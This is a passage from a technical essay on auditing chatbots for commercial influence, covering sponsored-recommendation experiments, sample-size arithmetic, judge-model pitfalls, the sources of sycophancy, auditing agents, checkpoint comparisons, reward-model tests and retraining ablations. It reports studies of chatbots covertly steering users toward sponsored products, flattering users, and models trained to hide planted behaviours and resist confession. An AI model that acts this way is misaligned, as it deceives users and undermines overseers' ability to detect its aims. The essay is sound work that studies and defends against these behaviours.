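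*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) provides the clearest evidence about people. In two preregistered experiments, 2,012 regular readers of e-books chose a book to receive. The researchers made a random fifth of the catalogue "sponsored", so about 20% of people would pick a sponsored book by chance. Of those using a search engine that listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 26.8% of those using a chatbot that showed them first but described them neutrally. The share was 61.2% when the chatbot had instructions to persuade and 40.7% when it had instructions to persuade covertly. Only 14.6% of participants in the covert group reported noticing any bias.

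Steering people does not necessarily harm them. The share of participants who kept their book instead of taking a dollar was about the same in every condition. But a developer that promises independent answers breaks that promise by steering people, even if they like what they get.

Random sponsorship is also the feature most worth copying in a test of a real product. Suppose 200 small shops agreed to a coin toss to determine which of them would buy ads in ChatGPT for three months. If the shops that advertised then appeared in ChatGPT's answers more often than the rest, advertising would be the cause, because random assignment would have made the two groups similar. The ads might still have worked indirectly, by bringing in extra sales and reviews that ChatGPT found on the web, so the tester would need to check which sources the answers cited.

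### A model that should fail

A test may find no sign that a commercial metric shaped training simply because the test is bad. Outsiders can check for this by running the same test on a positive control, a model known to have been trained on the metric. The ideal control would be another version of the model under test, trained on predicted retention, but outsiders seldom have one. For the attention tests, Chai Research's engagement-tuned chatbots could serve instead, if the company allowed access.

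A cheaper control is an ordinary model with a manipulative system prompt. The tester can write instructions of different strengths, from "end with a question where it feels natural" to "keep the user talking for as long as possible". If the test detects only the strongest version, a clean result rules out only a bias of about that strength. Wu and colleagues' sponsorship instruction can serve as a similar control in tests of whether a model steers users toward purchases. Such controls check the prompts and the scoring, but a habit learned in training may be subtler than one produced by an instruction.

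The scorers also need to be tested on conversations with planted faults, because if they cannot find those, they will not find real ones. The test could follow *AI Watchdog* (2026), in which the researchers scripted the faults. In turns biased towards a brand, the chatbot described one option warmly in two or three sentences and the alternative flatly in one. In other turns it flattered the user or claimed a human memory, such as the smell of bread. Two human coders then looked for the faults in a sample of 150 turns, of which 51 contained one.

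### Choosing what to compare

Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities:

chance of recommending a product with the commercial intervention − chance without it.

An outsider can observe the first of these but needs a substitute for the second, and every available substitute differs from it in some other way too.

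**Free and paid tiers.** According to Qiu and Mei, in May 2026 ChatGPT could show ads to users of its Free and Go tiers, but not to users of more expensive tiers. Comparing the tiers would isolate the effect of showing ads if they all ran the same model with the same instructions. However, *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) describes OpenAI's tiers as a finely graded menu, and they may differ in model, features and usage limits. For example, if a system prompt instructed the model to be brief with free users to save computing costs, the answers would differ for reasons unrelated to advertising. Comparing Go with Plus is somewhat better, since both groups pay.

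Even a perfect comparison of free and paid tiers would test only the display of ads (statement 5 in the earlier table). If advertisers' interests had shaped the weights (statement 6), users of both tiers would receive the same altered answers, so the tester would see no difference.

Software developers reach a model through an API, a programming interface that lets them choose the model and write their own system prompt. If a habit appears both in the app and in the API with a blank system prompt, it probably comes from the model's weights. If it appears only in the app, the source may be the app's system prompt, the web pages the app retrieves, or the app's use of a different model. The tester can then add a suspected instruction to the system prompt in the API and measure how much of the habit it reproduces.

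The API is a poor replacement for the app, however. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) sent each shopping question to the app and then, a fraction of a second after its answer arrived, to the API. On average, ChatGPT's two answers had 12.0% of their cited websites in common, and Gemini's had 14.8%. Some of the difference is ordinary variation, since two answers from the ChatGPT app to the same question shared only 26.0%. The logged-out app also did not show which model was answering. When the researchers asked, it named one, but they could not verify the reply.

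Comparing dated versions of a model from before and after a commercial change can reveal a change in the weights, which comparing tiers cannot. But companies often change many things at once. In February 2026 OpenAI retired GPT-4o within days of starting its ad test, so anyone who compared January's answers with March's could have mistaken the effect of a new model for the influence of advertising. A model can also change while keeping the same name. Maier and colleagues measured a sponsored rate of 45% for GPT-4o, whereas Wu and colleagues' figures imply about 71%. Maier and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had updated the model in between.

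Comparing two countries helps to separate the effects of ads from those of model updates. Suppose a chatbot names certain advertisers in 10% of its answers in both countries. After ads start in one country, the figure rises to 16% there and 14% in the other. The four-point rise common to both countries probably comes from an update, which leaves two points for the ads. Both countries presumably use the same weights, so this method again measures the effect of displaying ads and misses any influence on training. It also requires answers collected before the ads launch.

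### What the September 2026 audit measured

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues recently audited what chatbots tell people to buy. They took 117 product questions that real users had typed into chatbots and asked each one three times in five settings: the ChatGPT and Gemini websites, the OpenAI and Google APIs, and AI Overviews, the summaries Google places in its search results. They obtained 1,536 responses.

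Their most striking result concerns tone in the 700 answers in which the three consumer products recommended something. ChatGPT expressed a first-person preference, such as "my pick would be", in 79% of its answers, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. ChatGPT also called some product the best in 73% of its answers, compared with 43% for Gemini and 48% for AI Overviews.

The audit did not test whether commercial pressure affected these results. The researchers did not compare sessions with and without ads, or check whether the recommended brands were advertisers. The pattern also does not fit a simple explanation based on advertising. Google sells ads in and around AI Overviews, as Qiu and Mei report, yet AI Overviews had the lowest rate of personal endorsement. ChatGPT's manner could come from a system prompt, from sample answers in a chatty style, or from raters who like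 a definite recommendation.

Counting a model's questions can be a misleading way to measure whether it seeks engagement. Gemini asked a question to narrow the user's choice in 94% of its answers, AI Overviews in 97% and ChatGPT in 82%. A tester who treated every such question as an attempt to keep the user talking would rank ChatGPT as the least manipulative of the three, but the figures may only reflect how often each product asks about budgets.

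The audit's most useful finding for a test of advertising is how much the answers vary. When the researchers asked ChatGPT the same question twice, on average only 17.8% of all the products named appeared in both answers. The figure was 28.7% for Gemini and 42.1% for AI Overviews. All three figures are somewhat too low because the audit counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. Even so, a screenshot of ChatGPT recommending an advertiser proves very little, since the next answer might well recommend someone else.

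### How many answers a test needs

Because answers vary, the tester has to compare rates, and small differences in rates take many answers to detect. For two conditions with true rates p₁ and p₂, the number needed in each is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the stated size.

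Suppose closing hooks appear in 10% of answers without ads and 13% with them. The bracket is 0.09 + 0.1131 = 0.2031, the squared difference is 0.0009, and n comes to about 1,770 answers per condition. If the rate instead doubles to 20% with ads, about 200 answers per condition are enough. A test of that size can therefore detect a large bias but will usually miss a small one, such as the rise from 10% to 13%.

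A test that finds no cases can still miss a rare behaviour. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases in 1,000 independent answers is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. A tester who finds none therefore can't rule out a rate of about 0.3%, or roughly 3,000 cases a day in a product with a million conversations a day.

These figures assume independent answers, but repeated answers to the same prompt are correlated. With m answers per prompt and a correlation of c between them, the effective number of answers is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)c. Ten answers to each of 177 prompts make 1,770, but if c is 0.3, they give only about as much precision as 480 independent answers. Adding prompts therefore helps more than adding repeats. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues allowed for this correlation by calculating their margins of error over questions rather than answers.

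Asking the same prompts in both conditions recovers much of the loss, because differences between prompts cancel out. Maier and colleagues used such pairs to test whether users could defend themselves with a short request that the chatbot first list all the flights in a neutral table. Across ten open models, the request cut the rate of sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0%. In 1,000 pairs of trials, it removed a sponsored recommendation 465 times and introduced one 6 times. A split this uneven is practically impossible by chance, and a tester could look for the same kind of imbalance between answers with and without ads.

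### Scoring and publishing

Before scoring, someone other than the scorer should shuffle the answers and remove anything that identifies the condition, such as the tier, the date or an ad. Otherwise, scorers who expect the free tier to be worse will tend to rate it worse.

Most recent studies use a language model to score the answers, because there are thousands of them, too many for a few people. The choice of that model can matter more than the effect under study. When Maier and colleagues gave the same 1,000 replies to three judge models, the sponsored rate was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the judge. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* also lists known biases of such judges, which are swayed by length and the order of the options and favour their own output. The tester should have people score a random sample first and use the model only if its scores agree with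 theirs.

Scoring errors also increase the required sample size. Suppose a judge catches 80% of real hooks and wrongly flags 5% of clean answers. True rates of 10% and 13% then appear as 12.5% and 14.75%. The gap shrinks from 3 points to 2.25, and the required sample rises from 1,770 to about 3,650 per condition.

Simple mistakes can distort results even more. In their first attempt, Maier and colleagues set one judge model's word limit so low that it used every word on hidden reasoning and returned no verdict. As a result, they measured a sponsored rate of 4.7% instead of around 65%. In another case, the judge saw the tested model's private reasoning, which mentioned sponsors, and wrongly concluded that the user had been told about them. Neither error was visible in the written description of the method. A tester should therefore publish the code, the judge's instructions and every raw answer,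 along with the comparisons that showed no difference.

Publishing the prompts lets others repeat the test, but it also lets a developer train the model to pass it. One solution is to release half the prompts, keep the other half for the next round, and post a hash of the hidden half so that others can later check that it wasn't changed.

### Where flattery comes from

If a chatbot fails a sound test, the tester still has to explain why it behaved that way. Qiu and Mei point out that paid advertising, a platform's preference for its own products, and manipulation by third parties who plant text on web pages all have similar visible effects. Flattery, the behaviour people most often associate with engagement, is no easier to trace, and two papers from 2026 appear to disagree about its source.

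*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses training on human preferences using the formula in the first section, which multiplies an answer's starting probability by exp(r/b), where r is the reward and b is the drift penalty. Under this formula, training increases agreement with a user's mistake when the agreeing answers have a higher average value of exp(r/b) than the correcting ones. If training changes the model only slightly, comparing the average rewards is enough to predict the effect.

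To measure those rewards, they then added a mistaken hint from the user to factual questions and generated 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several candidate answers made a model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest. The increase in sycophancy grew with the number of candidates.

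Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open model families, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, at each stage of training to see when flattery appears. One benchmark tests whether a model abandons correct answers under pressure, another tests whether it adopts the user's stated opinions, and the third scores its advice on personal and moral problems.

After supervised fine-tuning, the models' flattery scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. On the advice benchmark, SmolLM3's score rose from 41.2% to 76.6% with supervised fine-tuning, then fell to 74.2% with preference training. OLMo 3's largest rise in agreement with users' opinions, 11.7 points, came from a final training stage that based rewards on automatically checkable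 answers.

Both results can be true. Suppose a model goes along with a user's mistake 20% of the time, b is 0.1, and the reward favours agreement by 0.1 on 35% of questions and correction by 0.1 on the rest. Training then raises agreement to about 40% on the first group and lowers it to about 8% on the second. The overall rate is 19.6%, almost unchanged, so an average over a whole benchmark could easily miss the doubling in the first group. Yang and colleagues also found that the preferred answers in all three families' preference data leaned further towards flattery than the rejected ones, which is the kind of bias that Shapira and colleagues' account requires.

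Yang and colleagues' models are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models wrote much of the material used for their supervised fine-tuning. Those larger models had been through preference training, so human preferences may have caused some of the small models' flattery indirectly, through the text the larger models wrote (route 6).

Neither team trained a model on retention or on votes from a commercial product, so their results show that a model can learn to flatter without any commercial metric. Flattery by a chatbot is therefore weak evidence about its developer's motives. An unusual amount of flattery, compared with similar models whose training is public, would be somewhat stronger evidence.

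Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that there will be more flattery when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it. Users who vote on ChatGPT's replies are rating answers to their own prompts, whereas paid labellers often judge answers to other people's questions. Nobody outside the companies has the data to check this conjecture at scale, but a developer that collects both kinds of rating could check it by having labellers judge the same pairs of answers that users had voted on.

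## Inferring from the model what it was trained to do

Testers use behavioural tests to check for habits they already suspect. Some researchers instead start from the trained model and try to infer what its training rewarded. An outsider can do a little of this with an ordinary account, but most of the methods require something from the company, usually a copy of the model from before the training in question.

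| Method | What the auditor needs | What the auditor gets |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Answers from the model before and after training; the earlier weights, if the auditor wants to check the result by retraining | A scoring rule that would explain the change |
| Auditing agent | An account that allows custom system prompts; for some tools, raw text input or the model's internal activity | A list of suspected behaviours |
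| Checkpoint comparison | Both checkpoints' scores for every possible next token, or their internal activity | Words or features that training made more prominent |
| Direct test of a reward model | Permission to submit answers to the company's reward model and read the scores | The amount that an engagement feature adds to the reward |

### Working back from answers to a reward

In inverse reinforcement learning, a researcher starts with a model's behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. The simplest version reverses the formula for reward training, p = p₀ × exp(r/b) / Z. For two answers to the same question, A and B, the constant Z cancels and leaves

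r(A) − r(B) = b × log(odds of A against B after training / odds before training).

In the earlier example, the odds of the answer that scored well on retention rose from 1 to about 7.4. The natural logarithm of 7.4 is about 2, so with b at 0.1 the auditor would correctly calculate a reward difference of 0.2, but would still not know whether that difference came from retention or helpfulness.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, tested a fuller version on models whose true reward they knew. They used reinforcement learning to make small open models less toxic, with a toxicity classifier as the reward, and then tried to recover that reward from the models' writing:

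1. The model before training and the model after it each continued the same prompt for about 20 tokens.
2. A program turned each continuation into a list of numbers, f₁, f₂ and so on, taken from the language model's own representation of the text.
3. The researchers assumed that the reward was a weighted sum, R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …, and treated the later model's continuation as the preferred one.
4. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the probability of that preference is 1 / (1 + exp(−a × [R(after) − R(before)])), where a is a fixed constant. The researchers looked for weights that made the observed preferences likely.

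Many different sets of weights can fit the same pairs, so Bou and colleagues estimated a probability distribution over the weights instead of one best set. They updated the distribution with five batches of pairs, one at a time.

The inferred reward ranked the trained model's continuation first in 75% of pairs for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and in 77% for one with 8 billion, compared with 50% for guessing. Given one toxic and one non-toxic text, it scored the non-toxic text higher 83% of the time with the smaller model and 92% with the larger. When the team repeated the exercise for helpfulness, the inferred reward ranked about 73% of pairs correctly at both sizes.

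They also retrained the original 1-billion-parameter model with the inferred reward in place of the classifier. The reward from the first batch failed badly because the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". Rewards from the second batch onwards reduced toxicity about as much as the real classifier had. In a separate comparison, one round of inference got 76% of pairs right and five rounds got 75%, so accuracy figures alone might not have revealed the problem.

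A commercial metric would be harder to recover than toxicity, because toxicity is often visible in a 20-token fragment, whereas a user's decision to come back may depend on a whole conversation. The weights also apply to unlabeled numbers, so the auditor cannot look up the weight on "retention". Bou and colleagues had texts with toxicity scores to compare with their inferred reward. An auditor would likewise need answers known to bring users back, which few people outside the companies have. Finally, the method infers a reward from any consistent change, so the auditor would infer one even if the developer had only fine-tuned the model on sample answers, with no reward at all.

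*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) solves the naming problem by fitting the reward to a rubric of named qualities. In one test, open models judged answers under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which discourages sycophancy. The fitted weight on sycophancy was still positive for Google's Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. An auditor could add "gives the user a reason to return" to such a rubric, but the method can only weight qualities that someone thought to list.

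### When two rewards fit equally well

Researchers call the underlying difficulty non-identifiability: several different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether training rewarded helpfulness or return visits, and compares these pairs of answers:

| Question | Answer A | Answer B | More helpful | Brings more users back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I descale a kettle? | Correct steps | Steps that leave out the rinsing | A | A |
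| Why does my code crash? | Finds the bug | General advice on bugs | A | A |
| What should I see in Lisbon in three days? | A plan for each day | A list of sights in no order | A | A |
| What should I see in Lisbon in three days? | A plan for each day | Two days, with the third promised for tomorrow | A | B |

The trained model favours answer A in the first three pairs. If each reward scores A one point above B, the Bradley–Terry rule (with a set to 1) gives each preference a probability of 73%, and all three together a probability of 39%, whichever reward the developer used. An auditor who began with even odds between the two rewards would still have even odds, even after 3,000 more pairs of this kind. Any mixture of the two rewards would fit the preferences equally well.

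In the fourth pair, the two rewards disagree. A preference for the plan that holds back the third day has a probability of 73% under the return-visit reward and 27% under the helpfulness reward. If the trained model shows that preference, the odds move to 2.7 to 1 in favour of the return-visit reward. Five independent pairs with the same result would move them to about 148 to 1. The auditor should therefore spend most of the effort on finding cases where the most helpful answer differs from the one most likely to bring the user back.

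Even then, the auditor has tested only the two explanations they started with. A model trained by paid labellers who happened to enjoy suspense would also favour the unfinished plan.

Bou and colleagues report that their distribution over the weights narrowed with each batch, and take this as evidence that the ambiguity was shrinking. That inference is risky because their calculation treats the uncertainty about each weight as independent of the others. If helpfulness and return visits rise together in every pair, the pairs determine the sum of the two weights but not their difference. Suppose each weight starts with a variance of 1, so the difference has a variance of 2. An exact calculation would leave the variance of the difference at 2 however many pairs arrived. The independent version computes each weight's variance as if the other weight were known, so each might fall to 0.01 and the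 difference would appear to have a variance of only 0.02. An auditor should check how closely the rival features move together across the pairs before trusting a narrow distribution.

### Auditing agents

An auditing agent is a language model that questions another model, follows up on odd answers and reports what it suspects. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well such agents work. They built 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. To instil a behaviour, they trained the model on either sample conversations or invented documents that described the behaviour, then used one of two methods to train it not to confess.

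The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and finished each run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary prompting and 58.0% with the best tool. With that tool, a second model wrote many varied openings and the target model continued them as plain text outside the chat format, which an ordinary chatbot account doesn't allow.

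Most of the gain came from the models trained on documents. The hardest models were those trained on sample conversations and then given the stronger training against confessing. The agent succeeded with these models in only 22.2% of runs across all the tools, and no tool beat ordinary prompting by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity helped on some models, but never as much as the best prompting tools.

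For a test of commercial influence, the results on individual behaviours matter more than the average. Three of the 14 behaviours resemble what an engagement-driven model might do: flattering the user, steering conversations to make the user attached, and promoting itself. The agent reliably found all three through ordinary prompting, because the models showed them in ordinary answers. An outsider with API access therefore has a reasonable chance of finding behaviours that appear this openly.

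Other relevant behaviours were harder to find. Training on votes could easily teach a model to defer to users who are wrong, but the agent identified this habit in only 17 of 64 runs with ordinary prompting. With summaries of longer automated conversations, it identified the habit in 41. Another set of models gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary prompting rarely exposed this. When the agent had a tool that made the models write the user's side of the conversation, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another, because the models produced users who mentioned working at Anthropic. A chatbot that became clingy only with people about to cancel a subscription would also be hard to catch, because it would treat everyone else normally.

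These success rates probably overstate how well the method works. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that emerge gradually from ordinary training, and their main results come from a single base model. An agent also gets ten guesses, so it can include "flatters the user" without penalty, whatever the transcripts contain. Since every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, the results don't show how often an agent would wrongly accuse a model that had none. Confessions are also unreliable. When the researchers altered the models' internal activity to make them more honest, the models often admitted to faults they did not have.

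### Comparing two checkpoints

An auditor with checkpoints from before and after a stage of training can look for what changed inside the model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions of a model on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text. They recorded the activations, the numbers a model computes between input and output, and averaged the difference between the two versions at each of the first five tokens. They translated this average difference into words, and also added it to the later model's activations while it answered questions, to exaggerate whatever the training had changed.

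The web text was unrelated to the training, but the traces were easy to read. For a model trained on risky financial advice, they included the words "stocks" and "investments". An AI agent given such clues and five questions identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of 33 models. Without the clues, it did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

The method worked so well because all 33 models had been trained narrowly on a single theme. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, no agent's average grade rose above the grade for naming the broad topic. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. A retention score would usually be one part of the reward in a long and varied post-training, which is much closer to the cases where the method failed. An auditor who finds nothing this way therefore adds almost no support to the company's denial.

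*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that works better on mixed training data and does not require access to the model's internal activity. For each position in a passage of web text, it compares the scores the two checkpoints give to every possible next token, then counts which tokens gained most often. The researchers tested it on a Llama model with 52 planted false beliefs about what reward models rate highly. The resulting list contained words related to at least a third of these beliefs, such as "chocolate" for the belief that reward models rate recipes with chocolate higher.

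Kocher and colleagues could make these matches because they had the list of beliefs. Without it, an auditor who saw "chocolate" would have only a clue to follow up. The choice of text also mattered. Words for colours, which related to a belief about Spanish answers, appeared when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text. Someone looking for commercial influence should therefore use text that includes goodbyes, shopping questions and conversations about cancelling a subscription.

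Some apparent differences come from the comparison tool. One such tool, the crosscoder, is a network trained to describe the activity of both checkpoints with one shared list of features, which lets an auditor find features that occur in only one of them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a case where these exclusive features disappeared after researchers changed how they trained the crosscoder. A simple safeguard is to compare a model with an identical copy of itself, since any difference the tool reports must then be false. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and its method passed.

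Even a real difference may reflect the texts used in the comparison rather than the training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes adapting the list of features in stages, which helps separate the effect of new texts from the effect of new weights, but the auditor then also needs the company's training data. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that the published success rates for two leading methods come from different tasks and cannot be compared, so an auditor cannot use them to choose a method.

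For release decisions (route 3), comparing a model with its earlier version may mislead, because every candidate went through similar training. The auditor should instead compare the released checkpoint with the candidates the developer rejected. If the released model gives users more reasons to come back than nine rejected candidates with equally good answers, the auditor should examine the launch criteria more closely.

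### Testing the reward model

If the company lets an auditor use its reward model, the auditor can test the claim much more directly. The auditor takes an answer, makes a copy that differs only in one engagement feature, and scores both. If the copy consistently scores higher, training pushed towards that feature, whatever the reward model's name or stated purpose. *RewardExplainer* (2026) automates much of this by proposing features that might explain a score, changing them in the answer and scoring it again. Using 50 pairs of answers, it identified six suspicious preferences in one public reward model, including preferences for redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language.

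Flattery, teasers, expressions of affection and questions are obvious features to test. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) reports that when a chatbot asked a curious question, users' next messages were longer and more exploratory than after otherwise similar replies. This result does not show whether users came back the next day, so a model's preference for such questions would be weak evidence that its training rewarded retention.

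Changing only one feature of an answer is hard. The safest edit is to delete a passage and leave the rest as it was. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) used deletion rules and checked the results. Its rule for closing summaries removed no final answers in 10,907 rewrites, but only 87% of the sentences its disclaimer rule deleted were disclaimers. Length is another complication, because flattering answers tend to be longer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a finding that a model trained to exploit a reward model's bias toward one of these traits also showed more of the other.

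A control sentence helps separate the effect of a teaser from the effect of added length. Suppose an auditor adds a teaser to 500 answers and a neutral sentence of the same length to a second set of copies. The teaser raises the total reward by 0.05 on average and the neutral sentence raises it by 0.01, so 0.04 comes from the teaser itself. With the drift penalty at 0.1, training would multiply the odds of a teaser by about exp(0.04/0.1), or 1.5. The auditor needs many answers because reward models also react to trivial changes. In *Reward Auditor* (2025), 21 of 26 reward models proved unreliable when researchers altered the prompts or reworded the answers.

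The auditor can check that the test works by building a reward model that should fail it. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes adding "Yes, you are right." to the start of a share of the training answers, for example 40%, to create a misleading link between agreement and reward. An auditor could plant teasers in the same way.

The auditor also needs ordinary reward models for comparison, because Shapira and colleagues found that many of them favour agreement without any commercial purpose. *One Bias After Another* (2026) took questions on which five reward models had scored the right answer highest, and measured how often each model switched to a wrong answer after the user suggested it. The rate ranged from 22% to 55% on a widely used test of general knowledge, so a company's reward model that switched 30% of the time would be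 unremarkable.

A developer that used direct preference optimisation has no separate reward model to test. If the auditor has the checkpoints from before and after training, they can still calculate the implied reward by comparing the odds of the edited and original answers under each, as in the formula above. Neither this calculation nor a test of a separate reward model can detect a metric that the developer used only to choose between finished models.

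### A tendency, not a reason

All these methods can show that a model or a reward favours something, but not why. OLMo 3 is a good example because its developers published its checkpoints and training data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter version after each stage of post-training by telling it that its answers were wrong. It gave in more than twice as often after preference training as before. This jump is much clearer than the one Yang and colleagues found with their own tests.

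The researchers therefore knew which stage had produced the change, but the preference data for that stage looked neutral. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) re-examined the case and could not find the cause in the data either. Removing 30,000 suspect pairs reduced the behaviour only slightly more than simpler filters did. The earlier paper traces the change to the models that had written the answers. When the models that wrote the preferred answers were more sycophantic than those that wrote the rejected ones, the trained model became more sycophantic too. An auditor who had only the finished model could easily have blamed user votes.

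Sometimes even the developer's own labels don't separate helpfulness from engagement. *WildReward* (2026) trains a reward model on users' reactions, graded on a five-step scale. The fourth step, "positive engagement", covers enthusiastic replies that build on the answer, such as "Great point! What about the dynamic case?" Such a reply suggests both that the answer helped and that the conversation will continue. A reward model trained on this scale might well favour answers that keep people talking, even if nobody at the company ever looked at retention figures.

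A result from any of these methods is most useful for deciding which document to request next. If a company's reward model adds 0.04 to a response's score for a teaser, the auditor should ask for the definition of the model's training labels and the analysis that led the team to use them.

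## Retraining without the metric and comparing the results

An auditor who finds that a model flatters people, and that its reward favours flattery, still does not know whether a commercial metric is the cause. To find out, the auditor needs to know how the model would have behaved if the developer had never used the metric. The most direct way to learn this is to repeat the training without the metric and compare the results. Researchers call an experiment that removes one ingredient of training in this way an ablation.

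An ablation tests whether a metric changed the model's behavior, not whether the developer used the metric. If a developer used return visits in training and denied it, the denial is false even if a model retrained without them behaves the same way.

### Setting up the comparison

Suppose a developer rewarded its model for predicted thumbs up (route 2), and an auditor wants to know how much flattery this caused. The auditor would proceed as follows:

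1. Choose one route to remove, in this case the thumbs-up reward.
2. Decide what, if anything, takes its place.
3. Keep everything else the same, including the starting checkpoint, the prompts, the other rewards, the drift penalty and the number of training steps.
4. Train several models with the signal and several without it. Each run gets its own random seed, a number that determines chance elements of training such as the order of the data.
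5. Test all the models with prompts and a scoring method that the auditor fixed before the training began.

The runs that share a recipe form one arm of the experiment. An arm trained with the signal is useful even though the released model already exists, because it shows whether the recipe is complete. If the released model flatters users 30% of the time and its retrained copies about 20% of the time, the recipe lacks something that made the released model more flattering. The auditor should find out what is missing before going on.

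Keeping everything else the same is hard. In Meta's experiment with heart reactions, Han and colleagues gave the heart reward its own set of prompts, drawn from real use of Meta AI. An auditor who dropped both the reward and the prompts would not know which had affected the results. Keeping the prompts and scoring the answers with the helpfulness reward would be better, although that reward may be less reliable on casual chat than on the questions it was built for.

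The tests should also allow for a change in either direction. Both of Meta's heart-trained models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the model without the heart reward, because users tend to leave a heart when a conversation is ending. A test only for an increase in closing questions, which one might expect from a signal chosen for its link with retention, would have missed this drop.

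### Why each arm needs several runs

Suppose the auditor trains three models per arm. Those trained with the thumbs-up signal flatter users in 18%, 20% and 22% of test conversations, and those trained without it in 11%, 12% and 13%. The averages are 20% and 12%, a difference of 8 points. The standard deviation is 2 points in one arm and 1 point in the other, so the standard error of the difference is

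√(2²/3 + 1²/3) ≈ 1.3 points.

The difference is about six times its standard error, which would be very unlikely if the signal had no effect. Three runs give only a rough idea of how much runs vary, so the 95% confidence interval extends more than the usual two standard errors on each side, from about 4 to 12 points.

With one run per arm, the auditor might have seen 18% against 13%, or 22% against 11%, and could not have distinguished either gap from chance. Collecting more answers from the same two models would not solve this. If the auditor asked the 18% model and the 22% model 10,000 questions each, the gap between them would be about seven standard errors. That would be good evidence that the two models differ, but both were trained with the same recipe, so the signal cannot explain the difference.

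One retraining experiment suggests how large such chance differences can be. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) retrained the open model OLMo 2 after removing preference pairs at random, which should have changed little. The original model complied with a certain kind of harmful request 7.6% of the time, and the three retrained models complied 6.8%, 8.2% and 6.7% of the time.

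In their live test, Han and colleagues compared one model at each reward weight and calculated significance by treating a million prompts per model as independent trials. Their results show that users gave the three models different numbers of hearts, but some of that difference could have come from random variation between training runs.

Adding a fourth run to each arm makes a misleading result less likely to arise by chance. If the signal had no effect, with three runs per arm, the three highest rates would all fall in the arm with the signal one time in 20. With four runs per arm, the four highest would do so one time in 70.

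### Deleting, replacing or weakening the signal

The result of an ablation depends on what, if anything, replaces the metric. If the auditor deletes the users' votes, the model also loses information about the casual conversations in which people vote, and it may get worse at them. If experts rate the same answers instead, the amount of data stays the same, but the ratings reflect the experts' own tastes. Experts sometimes prefer flattering answers too, so this comparison measures only the extra flattery that comes from asking users.

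Both choices are valid, but they answer different questions, and the auditor should say in advance which one matters. A developer that had already planned to pay for expert ratings could fairly ask for the comparison with experts. The auditor could also use a placebo by shuffling the votes among the answers. The model then trains on as many votes as before, but they contain no information about what users liked.

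Varying the weight of the signal provides further evidence. When Meta trained models with heart weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3, the share of answers containing "bye" was 0.72%, 2.0% and 2.8%, respectively. Three models that differed only by chance would appear in that order one time in six, so the order alone proves little. But in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, which explains the increase. Answer length barely changed, which rules out one common side effect of a new training recipe. Together, these facts make a good case that the reward caused the goodbyes, even without repeated runs.

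The effect of one weight does not reliably predict the effect of another. According to the formula for reward training, tripling the weight should cube the factor by which the odds of a "bye" increase. The odds rose 2.8-fold at a weight of 0.1, so they should have risen about 22-fold at 0.3, which would put "bye" in about 14% of answers. The actual rate was a fifth of that, because real training stops short of the optimum and the rate is an average over many kinds of conversation. The heart reward lowered the helpfulness score by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one, so tripling the weight quadrupled the loss. The auditor should therefore always include the weight that the developer used.

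### Training on sales, votes and likes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, directly on a kind of commercial success. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people chose the product they would buy, the candidate they would vote for or the post they would like. GPT-4o-mini played all 20 people from short biographies.

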